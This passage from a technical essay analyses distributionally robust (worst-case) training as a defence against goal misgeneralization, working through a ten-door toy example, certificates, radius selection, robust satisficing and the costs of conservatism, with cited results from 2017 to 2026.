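The ten doors offer a simple check. Let *a* be zero, measure cost by the number of doors, and score displaced coins by the intended goal. The proxy has zero loss at door 10, and the nearest failure is one door away, so its worst penalized loss is $\max(0,1-\lambda)$. The theorem then gives

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\big\{\lambda r+\max(0,1-\lambda)\big\}=\min(1,r).$$

The best dual multiplier is 1 for a radius below 1 and 0 for a radius above 1. This matches a direct argument. With a radius of $r$, the adversary can move a share $r$ of the coins from door 10 to door 9, up to all of them.

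The same calculation applies to policies that have partly stopped following the proxy. If the nearest door where the policy fails is $m$ doors from door 10, the worst-case loss is $\min(1,r/m)$.

| Policy | Worst-case loss, *r* = 0.5 | Worst-case loss, *r* = 1 | Worst-case loss, *r* = 4.5 | Deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens door 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Follows the coin at doors 6 to 10, otherwise opens door 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
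| Follows the coin except at door 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always follows the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ball contains the deployment distribution only if its radius is at least 4.5. At a radius of 0.5, worst-case training already penalizes the plain proxy heavily, but a model that fails behind five of the ten doors has a worst-case loss of only 0.1. At a radius of 4.5, the guarantee holds for every policy, though for the last imperfect policy the bound is five times the deployment loss.

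When training cases differ, the adversary must choose which ones to change, as in a knapsack problem. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result that the worst-case error rate depends on how far each correctly handled case is from the nearest failure. The adversary uses its budget on the cases closest to failure first. With *a* = 0.02, the proxy fails on 2% of the cases before the adversary changes anything, so the proxy's worst-case loss becomes $\min(1,0.02+r)$.

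### The training algorithm of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

For a neural network, even the penalized loss of a single case may be hard to compute. Sinha and colleagues identified conditions that make this easy and based a training method on them. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed, each training step has two parts.

1. Inner ascent: draw a training case $z$ and, starting from it, take gradient steps that increase $\ell(\theta,z')-\lambda c(z,z')$ by changing $z'$. The experiments used 15 such steps. Let $\hat z$ be the result.
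2. Outer update: change the parameters by an ordinary gradient step, with the altered case in place of the original, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,\hat z)$ for a step size $\alpha$.

We can treat $\hat z$ as fixed in the second part, even though it depends on $\theta$, because a slight change in $\hat z$ at a maximum has no first-order effect on the penalized loss.

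The method relies on smoothness. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the case changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the ground cost curves upward at a rate of at least 1, as squared distance does. If $\lambda$ is greater than $L$, the curvature of the penalty outweighs that of the loss, so the penalized loss has a single peak and the inner ascent quickly approaches it. With a smaller $\lambda$, which corresponds to a larger radius, there may be several peaks, and the ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

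Under these conditions, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where small parameter changes bring no first-order improvement, at about the same rate as average-case training. For a neural network, that point may not be close to the best achievable. The theorem therefore gives the method a reliable adversary, but it does not establish the fourth premise of the defense, that training finds a solution with close to the best achievable worst-case performance.

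Many networks also violate the smoothness condition because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst alteration for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every instance unless P equals NP. They recommend units with a smooth response. The ten-door loss also fails the condition, since it is flat at door 10 and jumps from 0 to 1 at door 9. Gradient ascent would have no slope to follow, so the adversary would have to try the doors one by one.

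The method also produces a certificate, a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss around the distribution that generated the data. With high probability, for every radius $r$ and price $\lambda$,

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(\theta,z')-\lambda c(z_i,z')\big)+\varepsilon_n ,$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the training cases and $\varepsilon_n$ allows for sampling error. Apart from $\varepsilon_n$, the bound is tightest at the average cost of the moves the adversary actually makes. For the proxy in the ten-door example, a price of 1/2 gives the bound $0.5r+0.5$. At this price the adversary moves every coin one door, and at $r=1$ the bound equals the true value of 1. At $r=0.2$ the bound is 0.6 and the true value is 0.2.

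The certificate is limited in practice because its error term can be very large for deep networks, and Sinha and colleagues left that term out of their plots. The inner ascent must also reach the true maximum, since stopping at a lower peak would make the supposed upper bound too low.

### The 2017 experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small smooth network. All the training methods reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images, and theirs was the most accurate on slightly altered ones. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training data. When they halved the penalty for altering images, the condition failed for more than 10% of the data, and their method did worse than the others under large alterations. They describe it as a heuristic in that range.

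The reinforcement learning test used cart-pole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Episodes end when the pole falls too far or after 400 steps. During training, the adversary shifted the state that followed each action toward states with lower reward. The researchers then changed the physics and averaged the length of 1,000 episodes:

| Test environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
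|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent performed no worse than the ordinary agent in the original environment and kept the pole upright much longer in the harder ones. But the ordinary agent's failures in the harder environments look like failures of ability, because keeping the pole upright was the task in every environment and the setup didn't separate that goal from a proxy. The results are good evidence that worst-case training can preserve skill under changed physics, but weak evidence about which goal an agent learns.

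### Deep networks in 2025 and 2026

Later work on deep networks has mostly used image classification. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a fixed penalty for moving the data corresponds to some radius, but not necessarily the one the designer wants. They instead set the radius and approximate the worst-case loss to first order in it. They used this method to fine-tune five networks that others had already trained to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny color photographs in ten classes. The adversary could change the images by an average of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, measured by the largest change to any pixel, with larger changes weighted more heavily ($p=2$).

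Accuracy against this adversary rose in all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. In the best-documented case, it rose from 43.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 1 to 3.6 points. Three networks that had originally trained on additional data became somewhat less accurate against an adversary that can change each image by at most 8/255.

These accuracies are probably too high, because a stronger attack would find worse distributions. Le and colleagues tested Bai and colleagues' attack on another CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy fell from 84.6% on unaltered images to 46.7%. Their own search for nearby failures, which also optimizes how the adversary allocates its budget, lowered accuracy to 25.2% at the same radius. With a plain average budget ($p=1$), accuracy fell to 12.9%, while the best attack with a separate limit for each image left it at 55.5%. An adversary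 with an average budget does more damage because it can use less of the budget on images the network already gets wrong and more on others.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but an attack gives only a lower bound. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, describes calculating the worst-case loss exactly as intractable in general and reviews the usual substitutes. One multiplies the radius by the loss's maximum rate of increase, known as its Lipschitz constant. This gives a true upper bound, but it is often much higher than the actual worst-case loss. Another uses gradients at the data points, which approximate the worst-case loss for small radii but don't give a true bound.

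Chu's alternative uses the largest rise in loss that moves of each length can cause, and takes the lowest concave curve above those values as the bound. For the proxy in the ten-door example with *a* = 0, the rise is 0 for moves shorter than one door and 1 for longer ones. The concave curve is $\min(1,r)$, which is the exact answer. At a radius of 4.5 it gives 1, while the Lipschitz bound gives 4.5, even though the loss can never exceed 1. For deep networks, Chu computes a looser version layer by layer, which was still tighter than the Lipschitz bound in a regression experiment.

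These image budgets are small compared with the image changes that distinguish one goal from another. In the earlier grayscale picture, moving the coin changed some pixels by 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255. An adversary with a plain average budget of 8/255 could move the coin in about 6% of the pictures, or about 0.4% with $p=2$. If each picture had its own limit of 8/255, the adversary could not move the coin in any of them.

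The choice of loss creates a further problem. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Le and colleagues prove that a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong under the worst distribution can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that makes no errors. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy had the higher worst-case error.

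The ten-door example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model always gives the coin's door a probability of 0.11 and every other door slightly less. It opens the right door every time, with a cross-entropy of 2.2. Suppose a second model gives door 10 a probability of 1 when the coin is there, and otherwise gives door 10 a probability of 0.51 and the coin's door 0.49. It always opens door 10, and its cross-entropy never exceeds 0.71. Worst-case training on cross-entropy would select the second model, which follows the proxy.

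The bound on the failure rate still holds with this loss. A model that opens the wrong door gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each error has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 would therefore limit errors to about 10%, while the second model's 0.71 gives a limit above 100%, which offers no protection. The worst-case loss must be low in absolute terms to support the guarantee, so having a lower loss than another model is not enough.

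### When worst-case training amounts to regularization

Regularization adds a penalty to the average loss, usually to discourage overly complicated or sensitive models. For some ambiguity sets, worst-case training does the same thing in another form. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a small chi-squared ball of radius $r$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]},$$

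so the adversary in effect penalizes variation in the loss. For the proxy at *a* = 0.02, the mean loss is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The formula is exact here until the loss reaches 1, and at the deployment distribution's distance of 39.5 it gives 0.9, the proxy's deployment loss. At *a* = 0 the variance is zero, and so is the penalty.

For transport balls, the penalty depends on how quickly the loss changes as cases move. With $p=1$, the average loss plus $r$ times the Lipschitz constant is always an upper bound on the worst-case average loss, and Kuhn and colleagues show that it is exact when the loss is convex in the case and the cases can lie anywhere in space. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives other sufficient conditions for an exact match. With $p$ above 1, a smooth loss and a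 small radius, the penalty is approximately $r$ times an average of the gradient's size at the training cases. Neither penalty describes the effect of large shifts in a neural network's inputs well, because gradients at the training cases may miss a distant failure and a Lipschitz constant may greatly exaggerate it.

Linear regression makes the link to adversarial training exact. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study squared error when the adversary may change the inputs $x_i$ but not the correct answers $y_i$. For a model with weights $\beta$ and $p=2$, the worst-case loss is

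$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(x_i^\top\beta-y_i)^2}+r\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

where $\|\beta\|_*$ measures the size of the weights. With a suitable choice of that measure, minimizing this loss is the same as square-root Lasso, an established regression method that penalizes large weights. As $p$ grows without limit, the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. For values of $p$ in between, each case gets its own budget, subject to a limit on all the budgets together.

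In this setting, a larger radius penalizes the model more for depending on any input, and Stefansson and colleagues show that beyond a certain radius the best weights are all zero. If the coin's position were one of the inputs, the most robust model would ignore it. This result depends on moved inputs keeping their old answers. In the ten-door calculations, moving the coin changes the right answer, so worst-case training penalizes a model that ignores the coin.

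## How large the set should be

A radius of 4.5 covers deployment in the ten-door example, but we know this only because the example specifies the deployment distribution. A designer who doesn't know that distribution has to choose a radius to cover two differences. The first is between the collected sample and the training distribution it came from. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so a radius meant to cover it should shrink too. The second is any difference between the training and deployment distributions, which more training data does not reduce.

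If the sample lies within $s_n$ of the training distribution, and the training distribution lies within $\eta$ of the deployment distribution, then a ball of radius $s_n+\eta$ around the sample contains the deployment distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the radius this way, and the designer has to supply $\eta$. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses one radius for both sampling error and distribution shift, and protects against shift only if the set contains the test distribution.

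The shift to deployment can contribute far more distance than sampling error does. For the ten doors with *a* = 0.02, a sample of 10,000 cases is on average about 0.007 doors from the training distribution. Deployment is 4.4 doors away, about 600 times as far. With *a* = 0, every sample has all its coins behind door 10 and matches the training distribution exactly, so the right radius for sampling error is zero and the whole distance of 4.5 doors comes from the shift.

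### Covering sampling error

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the radius so that the ball around the sample contains the training distribution with a given confidence. If each case consists of $d$ numbers, the radius for $n$ cases is of order

$$n^{-1/\max(2,d)}.$$

Halving the radius takes four times as much data when each case is one number, and about a thousand times as much when each case is ten numbers. The grayscale picture from earlier has 4,096 pixels, so at this rate the radius for a million pictures is only about 0.3% smaller than the radius for one. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the rate is essentially optimal, so a better proof would not help much.

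However, the same tutorial points out that a ball containing the training distribution is sufficient for a valid guarantee but not necessary. The guarantee requires only that the worst-case loss over the ball be at least as high as the model's expected loss on the training distribution. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy used a requirement that is also weaker than containment. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) explains that their ball only has to contain some distribution under which the best model for the true distribution is also the best. A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is then enough when the dimension is fixed and the sample size $n$ grows without limit.

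Gao proved a guarantee with nearly the same rate for finite samples. Over a small ball, the adversary raises the average loss by roughly the radius times a measure of the loss's sensitivity. The sampling error in that average is roughly the same measure divided by $\sqrt n$, so a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, covers the error for all candidate models at once, apart from a remainder of order $1/n$. The improvement is possible because estimating a model's expected loss takes far less data than estimating an entire distribution.

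This smaller radius has a serious drawback for goal misgeneralization, because it bounds the loss only on the distribution that produced the sample. The ball may not contain even that distribution, let alone a shifted one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees require a radius that vanishes as the sample grows. DRO in this form addresses overfitting more than distribution shift.

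Exact radii also depend on quantities that designers rarely know. Long and colleagues give a formula for cases that are single numbers, using the strictest transport distance, which counts only the longest move. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sample of 100 needs a radius of 0.14 for 95% confidence. If the density may fall to a hundredth of that level anywhere in the range, the formula gives 13.6, although no two numbers in the range are more than 1 apart. Practitioners therefore usually choose the radius by testing on held-out data, which loses the formal guarantee.

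Another problem is that held-out data normally come from the training distribution. When *a* = 0, the proxy and the intended rule both succeed on every held-out case, so any radius that produces either rule gets a perfect score. Validation therefore gives no reason to prefer a large radius to a small one.

### A bound on the loss in deployment

Li and colleagues derive a bound on the loss in deployment for a radius of any size. Write $V_P$ and $V_D$ for the lowest expected losses that any model can achieve in training and in deployment, and $\theta_P$ for a model that achieves $V_P$. Suppose the loss is bounded and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, for every model. If training finds the model with the lowest worst-case loss around the sample, then with high probability

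$$\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\hat\theta,Z)]-V_D\ \le\ L\min_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}W_c(Q,D)+\Big(\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta_P,Z)]-V_P\Big)+(V_P-V_D)+e_n .$$

The left-hand side is the trained model's excess loss in deployment over the best model for that environment. The first term on the right is $L$ times the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the ball, so it accounts for the part of the shift that the ball leaves out. Enlarging the ball reduces this term, which reaches zero once the ball contains the deployment distribution.

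The next term, the penalty for robustness, is how much the adversary can raise the loss of the best training model, so it starts at zero and cannot fall as the radius grows. The third term, the gap between environments, doesn't depend on the radius. It is negative if deployment is harder than training even for the best model, because the excess loss on the left already excludes the loss that no model could avoid. The last term, $e_n$, is estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension.

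The bound for average-case training is similar, but it has no penalty and uses the full distance $W_c(P,D)$ in the first term. Robust training therefore improves the bound only if it reduces the first term by more than the penalty, which does not always happen. In an example from the same work, every training case is the number 1 and the loss is $|1-\theta z|$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Average-case training chooses $\theta=1$, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. If deployment consists of a single number at distance $s$ from 1, the bound for average-case training is $s$ plus the environment gap. The bound for DRO replaces $s$ with $\max(0,s-r)+r$, which is never smaller than $s$. At radii above 1, DRO switches to $\theta=0$, a model that ignores $z$.

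The ten-door example is more favorable. Moving a coin by one door changes the loss by at most 1, so $L=1$. The intended rule is a best training model and has zero loss whichever door the coin is behind, so the penalty and the gap are both zero. At *a* = 0, ignoring estimation error, the bound is $4.5-r$ when the radius $r$ is below 4.5 and zero otherwise. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when $r$ is above 3.5.

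The size of the radius matters in this example because real training stops short of the optimum. At *a* = 0, any policy that fails behind some door has a positive worst-case loss at every positive radius, because the adversary can always move a few coins there. A perfect optimizer would therefore find the intended rule even at a radius of 0.001.

### When the radius is too small

Suppose a policy opens the coin's door if the coin is within $k$ doors of door 10, and opens door 10 otherwise. The nearest coin position where it fails is $k+1$ doors from door 10, so by the earlier formula its worst-case loss at *a* = 0 is $\min(1,r/(k+1))$.

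Suppose the radius is 0.1 and training may return any policy whose worst-case loss is within 0.05 of the lowest achievable, which is zero. The plain proxy has a worst-case loss of 0.1, so it fails. A policy that is right only at doors 9 and 10 has a worst-case loss of 0.1/2 = 0.05, so it passes. In deployment this policy opens the wrong door 80% of the time, because worst-case training corrected the proxy only at door 9, the nearest door, and left it in place at the other eight.

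At a radius of 4.5, even the policy that fails only at door 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.5, so training accurate to 0.05 can't return any policy of this kind. The table gives the highest failure rate in deployment among the policies that pass.

| Radius | Training accurate to 0.01 | Training accurate to 0.05 | Training accurate to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 80% | 90% |
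| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A radius of 0.5 is only a ninth of the distance to deployment. It seems to be enough when training is accurate to 0.05, but only if each policy is always right or always wrong at a given door. A policy might instead open door 10 by mistake with a probability of 10% for each door the coin is away from door 10, so that it fails 10% of the time at door 9 and 90% of the time at door 1. The adversary then adds 0.1 to the expected loss for every door it moves a coin. At a radius of 0.5 the worst-case loss is 0.05, so the policy passes, but it fails 45% of the time in deployment. A radius of 4.5 would give it a worst-case loss of 0.45, far above the tolerance.

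A general rule follows from the result of Zhang, Yang and Gao that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the radius. If losses are never negative and deployment is at distance $w$ from training, with $w$ larger than $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \frac{w}{r}\,R(\theta),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the worst-case loss at radius $r$. The policy that fails by chance meets this limit exactly, since 4.5/0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45. A designer can therefore compensate for a radius that is nine times too small by bringing the worst-case loss down to a ninth of the level that would otherwise be acceptable. But without some estimate of $w$, nobody can tell how low that is.

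### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method from 2023 that has no radius. The designer instead chooses $\tau$, an acceptable average loss on the sample, which must be at least as high as the lowest achievable. Training then looks for the model with the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \tau+\kappa\,W_c(Q,\hat P_n),$$

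where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution of the sample. The number $\kappa$, called fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise above $\tau$ as conditions move away from the sample. DRO protects fully inside its ball and says nothing directly about distributions outside it, whereas satisficing allows the loss to grow with distance but limits the growth everywhere.

The corresponding deployment bound replaces DRO's first term with $\kappa W_c(P,D)$ and its penalty with the difference between $\tau$ and the lowest average loss on the sample. The gap between environments stays the same, and the estimation error again shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. A larger $\tau$ allows lower fragility but raises the loss in familiar conditions.

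For the ten doors with *a* = 0, a policy whose nearest failure is $m$ doors away has a fragility of $(1-\tau)/m$. The proxy's fragility is $1-\tau$, the policy that fails only at door 1 has a ninth of that, and the intended rule has zero. Satisficing therefore ranks the policies correctly without anyone choosing a radius, but the deployment bound still depends on the distance. With $\tau=0$, the policy that fails only at door 1 has a fragility of 1/9, so its deployment loss is at most 0.5 if the shift is 4.5 doors and at most 1 if the shift is 9.

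Which method has the better bound depends on what the designer knows. If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO can use that size as its radius, and the first term of its bound disappears. Li and colleagues use the same information to set $\tau$ to the highest loss that the average-case solution could have within that distance. Under additional regularity conditions, the two methods then have about equal penalties, but satisficing keeps a first term of $\kappa$ times the distance, so DRO has the lower bound, apart from estimation error.

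If the direction is known but not the size, the designer has to guess how far conditions will move. DRO uses the distance to the guessed distribution as its radius, and satisficing uses the loss of the average-case solution there as $\tau$. Satisficing now has the smaller penalty, because DRO also guards against every other direction. Its first term is also smaller if the guess is low enough, namely when

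$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\ \le\ 1-\frac{\kappa}{L}.$$

For example, if $\kappa$ is half of $L$, the guess must be at most half the true distance. When the guess is right or too high, DRO has the smaller first term but satisficing has the smaller penalty, so the theory doesn't determine which is better overall.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of Scarf's inventory problem with two products, in which running out of the second product costs more. An ordinary transport ball would leave the order in this problem unchanged at every radius, so they allowed the adversary only to shift average demand. They fixed the size of the shift, which was known, and drew its direction at random 500 times. DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse than average-case training. DRO's advantage over average-case training was uneven because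 DRO ordered more of the second product, which helped greatly when demand for that product rose and hurt somewhat when it did not.

When the direction of the shift was known, the results depended on whether the shift raised demand for the product that robust methods protect anyway. If demand rose for that product, both methods beat average-case training when the guess was far too low, and satisficing could do better than DRO. If demand rose mainly for the other product, larger guesses made both methods worse, and satisficing worsened faster.

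In a second simulation, ten stores could exchange stock or place emergency orders. When early orders were cheap and the guessed radius was too large, DRO stocked so heavily that its total cost was well above that of average-case training. When early orders were expensive, DRO reacted more cautiously and could do better than satisficing.

These are inventory problems with few variables, so they are only indirect evidence about learned goals. The distinction between the size and direction of a shift still applies, though. A designer who expects the coin to move knows something about the direction of the shift, while one who has never considered the coin's position knows neither the direction nor the size. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

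### Radii learned from earlier tasks

If a designer has handled many similar tasks, the shifts in those tasks may indicate how large the next shift will be. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) develops a procedure based on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to give guarantees about the next one. A model first predicts, for each calibration task, the distance between the true distribution and the center of the ambiguity set, which may be the sample or the output of another model. The designer then ranks the amounts by which these predictions fell short and adds one of them to the prediction for the new task. With 99 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, the designer adds the 95th smallest amount.

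If the new task and the calibration tasks are exchangeable, so that every order of them is equally likely, the new task's shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, apart from ties. The ball therefore contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is an average over tasks and may be lower for some kinds of task. The procedure also requires the true distance for each calibration task, which is available in simulations but seldom elsewhere. If only estimates are available, the confidence falls by the probability that the estimate for the new task is too low.

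Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated inventory tasks. The calibrated balls contained the true distribution in 95.5% of them, compared with 91.1% for balls centered on the sample with a radius set by resampling. However, average regret was higher with the learned center (1.22) than with the sample as the center (0.68). Three ways of setting the radius around the learned center gave exactly the same regret, because in this problem the radius raises the estimated cost without changing the best order. Coverage varied from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size.

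A second experiment used tasks unlike the calibration tasks, with 1,000 in each condition. Guo could only approximate the transport distance in this experiment, so the figures are estimates of how often the set contained the true distribution.

| Condition | Center: the sample | Center: predicted from context |
|---|---|---|
| Within the familiar range | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Unfamiliar low range | 95.5% | 91.0% |
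| Unfamiliar high range | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong predictive model | 68.9% | 19.4% |

The guarantee held well when the new tasks resembled the old ones and failed most when the assumptions behind the prediction were wrong. Goal misgeneralization is closer to the second case, because it arises from a change that designers did not represent in their training or test conditions.

Updating the radius during use worked better than keeping it fixed. In a sequence of 1,500 steps with changing conditions, a rule that adjusted the radius after each outcome covered 94.9% of the steps and recovered within 123 observations of an abrupt shift. A fixed calibrated radius covered 59.3% and never recovered. For an agent that may pursue the wrong goal, updating helps only if someone can recognize the early failures and those failures are tolerable.

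Designers can also train the radius together with the decisions that depend on it. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) tested this on stock portfolios, using a neural network to predict a new radius from recent market conditions. The predicted radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for the best fixed radius, and the annual return was slightly lower, at 26.3% against 27.5%. The predicted radii were supposed to cover 90% of forecast errors but covered 75.5%, because training also rewarded small radii and profitable decisions. Without the penalty for poor coverage, the average radius shrank to 1.0, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. Learning the radius therefore creates pressure to make it too small, and rare shifts may do little to counter this.

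### Why covering a quantile is not enough

Conformal prediction more often calibrates a threshold than a distance. Each calibration case has a score, such as the size of a prediction error, and the method picks a threshold that a new score will fall below with, say, 95% probability. Long and colleagues subtract the sample's own 95% quantile from this threshold to get a number that resembles a radius. They recommend it only as a rough starting point for choosing a radius. The method controls one quantile, and two distributions that share a quantile may differ greatly elsewhere.

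In the ten-door example with *a* = 0.02, let a case's score be the coin's distance from door 10. The 95% quantile is zero whether the displaced coins are all behind door 9 or all behind door 1, although each displaced coin must move eight doors to turn the first distribution into the second. With 10,000 calibration cases, the conformal threshold and the implied radius would almost certainly be zero too. The threshold is valid, since at least 95% of new coins are behind door 10. But the ball would contain only the sample, and the threshold would not reflect where the coin is in the 2% of cases that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

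A stricter target would cover those cases but require more data. Of the three methods that Long and colleagues compare, the one that needs the least data takes at least 29 scores to set a threshold that covers 90% of new cases with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to cover 99.9%. A threshold calibrated before a shift also loses its guarantee afterward unless the designer adds an allowance for the shift, which again requires an estimate of $\eta$.

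### Where a designer could learn the size of a shift

The most direct evidence of how large the set should be is a sample from the new environment. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) measures the transport distance between samples from the two environments and multiplies it by a factor between 0.5 and 1, because samples of very different sizes can make a shift look larger than it is. It also describes a stress test, which generates an artificial distribution at this reduced distance and checks candidate settings against it.

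For the ten doors, 20 observations of deployment would be enough to estimate the average distance of 4.5 with a standard error of about 0.6. The designer needs to see only where the coins are, not whether the agent opened the right doors. But about 18 of the 20 would be distinguishing cases, and a designer who could also supply the correct feedback for them might add them to the training data and have less need to estimate the radius.

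Without a sample, the designer has to rely on judgment. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from an estimate of how likely each feature is to shift. If the designer knows nothing more, the method assumes the most uncertain pattern of shifts consistent with those estimates, then uses a statistical test to set the radius and the penalty for changing each feature. This suits features whose variability people understand, such as a sensor that drifts. It would not help a designer who is confident that the coin stays in place, because the method would then set a high penalty for moving it.

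Past deployments of similar systems could help determine how large the set should be, and so could deliberately varying a simulator's settings. Both sources cover only the kinds of change that have already happened or that someone thought to simulate. A proxy goal that survived earlier testing is more likely to fail under a kind of change that neither source covers.

The designer could also avoid the estimate by choosing a radius large enough to include every possible distribution. For the ten doors, a radius of 9 would be enough, since no coin can be more than 9 doors from door 10, and the intended rule would still have zero worst-case loss. For pictures of a game level, a ball that large would include random noise and levels with no coin. The lowest achievable worst-case loss could then be so high that a model could achieve it while still following the proxy.

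## What worst-case training gives up

A set that is too large can hide the proxy, and it can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. The second cost is conservatism, which means performance given up in likely conditions in order to guard against unlikely ones. Let $P$ be the distribution that the designer considers likely, usually the training distribution, and let $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ be the model that worst-case training produces. Its conservatism is

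$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta_{\text{rob}},Z)]-\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

Conservatism differs from the robustness penalty in the deployment bound, which measures how much the adversary can hurt the best training model. In the ten-door example so far, conservatism is zero because the intended rule has no loss anywhere.

A designer may accept some conservatism, as people do when they buy insurance. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with ambiguity aversion, a widely observed preference for known odds over unknown ones that might be better.

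### Four sources of conservatism

Two changes to the ten-door example create a trade-off. The coin now sometimes moves to another door after the agent has looked, and the agent can choose to leave every door closed, for a loss of 0.1. Opening the door where the agent saw the coin has an expected loss of $q$, the share of cases in which the coin moves. In likely conditions, $q$ is 0.02.

Conservatism can come from a set that is too large. If the set allows $q$ to reach 0.05, worst-case training still produces a policy that opens the doors, since 0.05 is less than 0.1. If the designer allows 0.2 to be safe, the policy leaves the doors closed. The loss in likely conditions then rises from 0.02 to 0.1, so conservatism is 0.08. The entire increase happens when the limit on $q$ passes 0.1.

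A set can also contain implausible distributions even when every number used to build it is correct. Suppose the coin moves only when two latches both fail, and each latch fails in 20% of cases. If the latches are independent, the coin moves in 4% of cases and the agent should open the door. A Fréchet set, which fixes how often each latch fails but not how often they fail together, includes a distribution in which they always fail together. Under that distribution the coin moves in 20% of cases, so the agent again leaves the doors closed, giving up 0.06.

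Outliers and unlearnable noise cause a different problem. In the original training data, with *a* = 0.02, coins stay put and the agent must open a door. If 5% of rooms contain no coin, every policy has a loss of 1 in those rooms. An adversary that can multiply the weight of any case by up to 10 gives half the weight to empty rooms and a fifth to displaced coins. The proxy then has a worst-case loss of 0.7 and the intended rule 0.5. If the adversary can multiply weights by 20, it puts all the weight on empty rooms. The proxy and the intended rule then both have a worst-case loss of 1, as does a policy that always opens door 3, even though that policy fails in almost every training case.

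Even with a well-chosen set of distributions, the worst-case criterion can lead to a poor choice because it doesn't account for what is achievable under each distribution. Suppose the coin moves in 2% of cases in calm rooms and 15% in windy ones, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. Worst-case training leaves the doors closed, because the loss from doing so is 0.1 in either kind of room, which is less than the 0.15 risked in windy ones. This reduces the loss by 0.05 in windy rooms but increases it by 0.08 in calm ones, so it lowers the average loss only if more than about 62% of rooms are windy.

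### Rare disasters in power planning

Transport balls tend to inflate the probability of rare events, because they limit the amount of probability moved and not the factor by which an event's probability grows. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small electricity-planning problem. Demand is usually 1, 1.5 or 2 units, but has a 1% chance of being 4. Generation costs 1 per unit, unmet demand costs 10, and new capacity costs 0.4. The transport budget of 0.15 can move 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, which raises the extreme event's probability from 1% to 8.5%.

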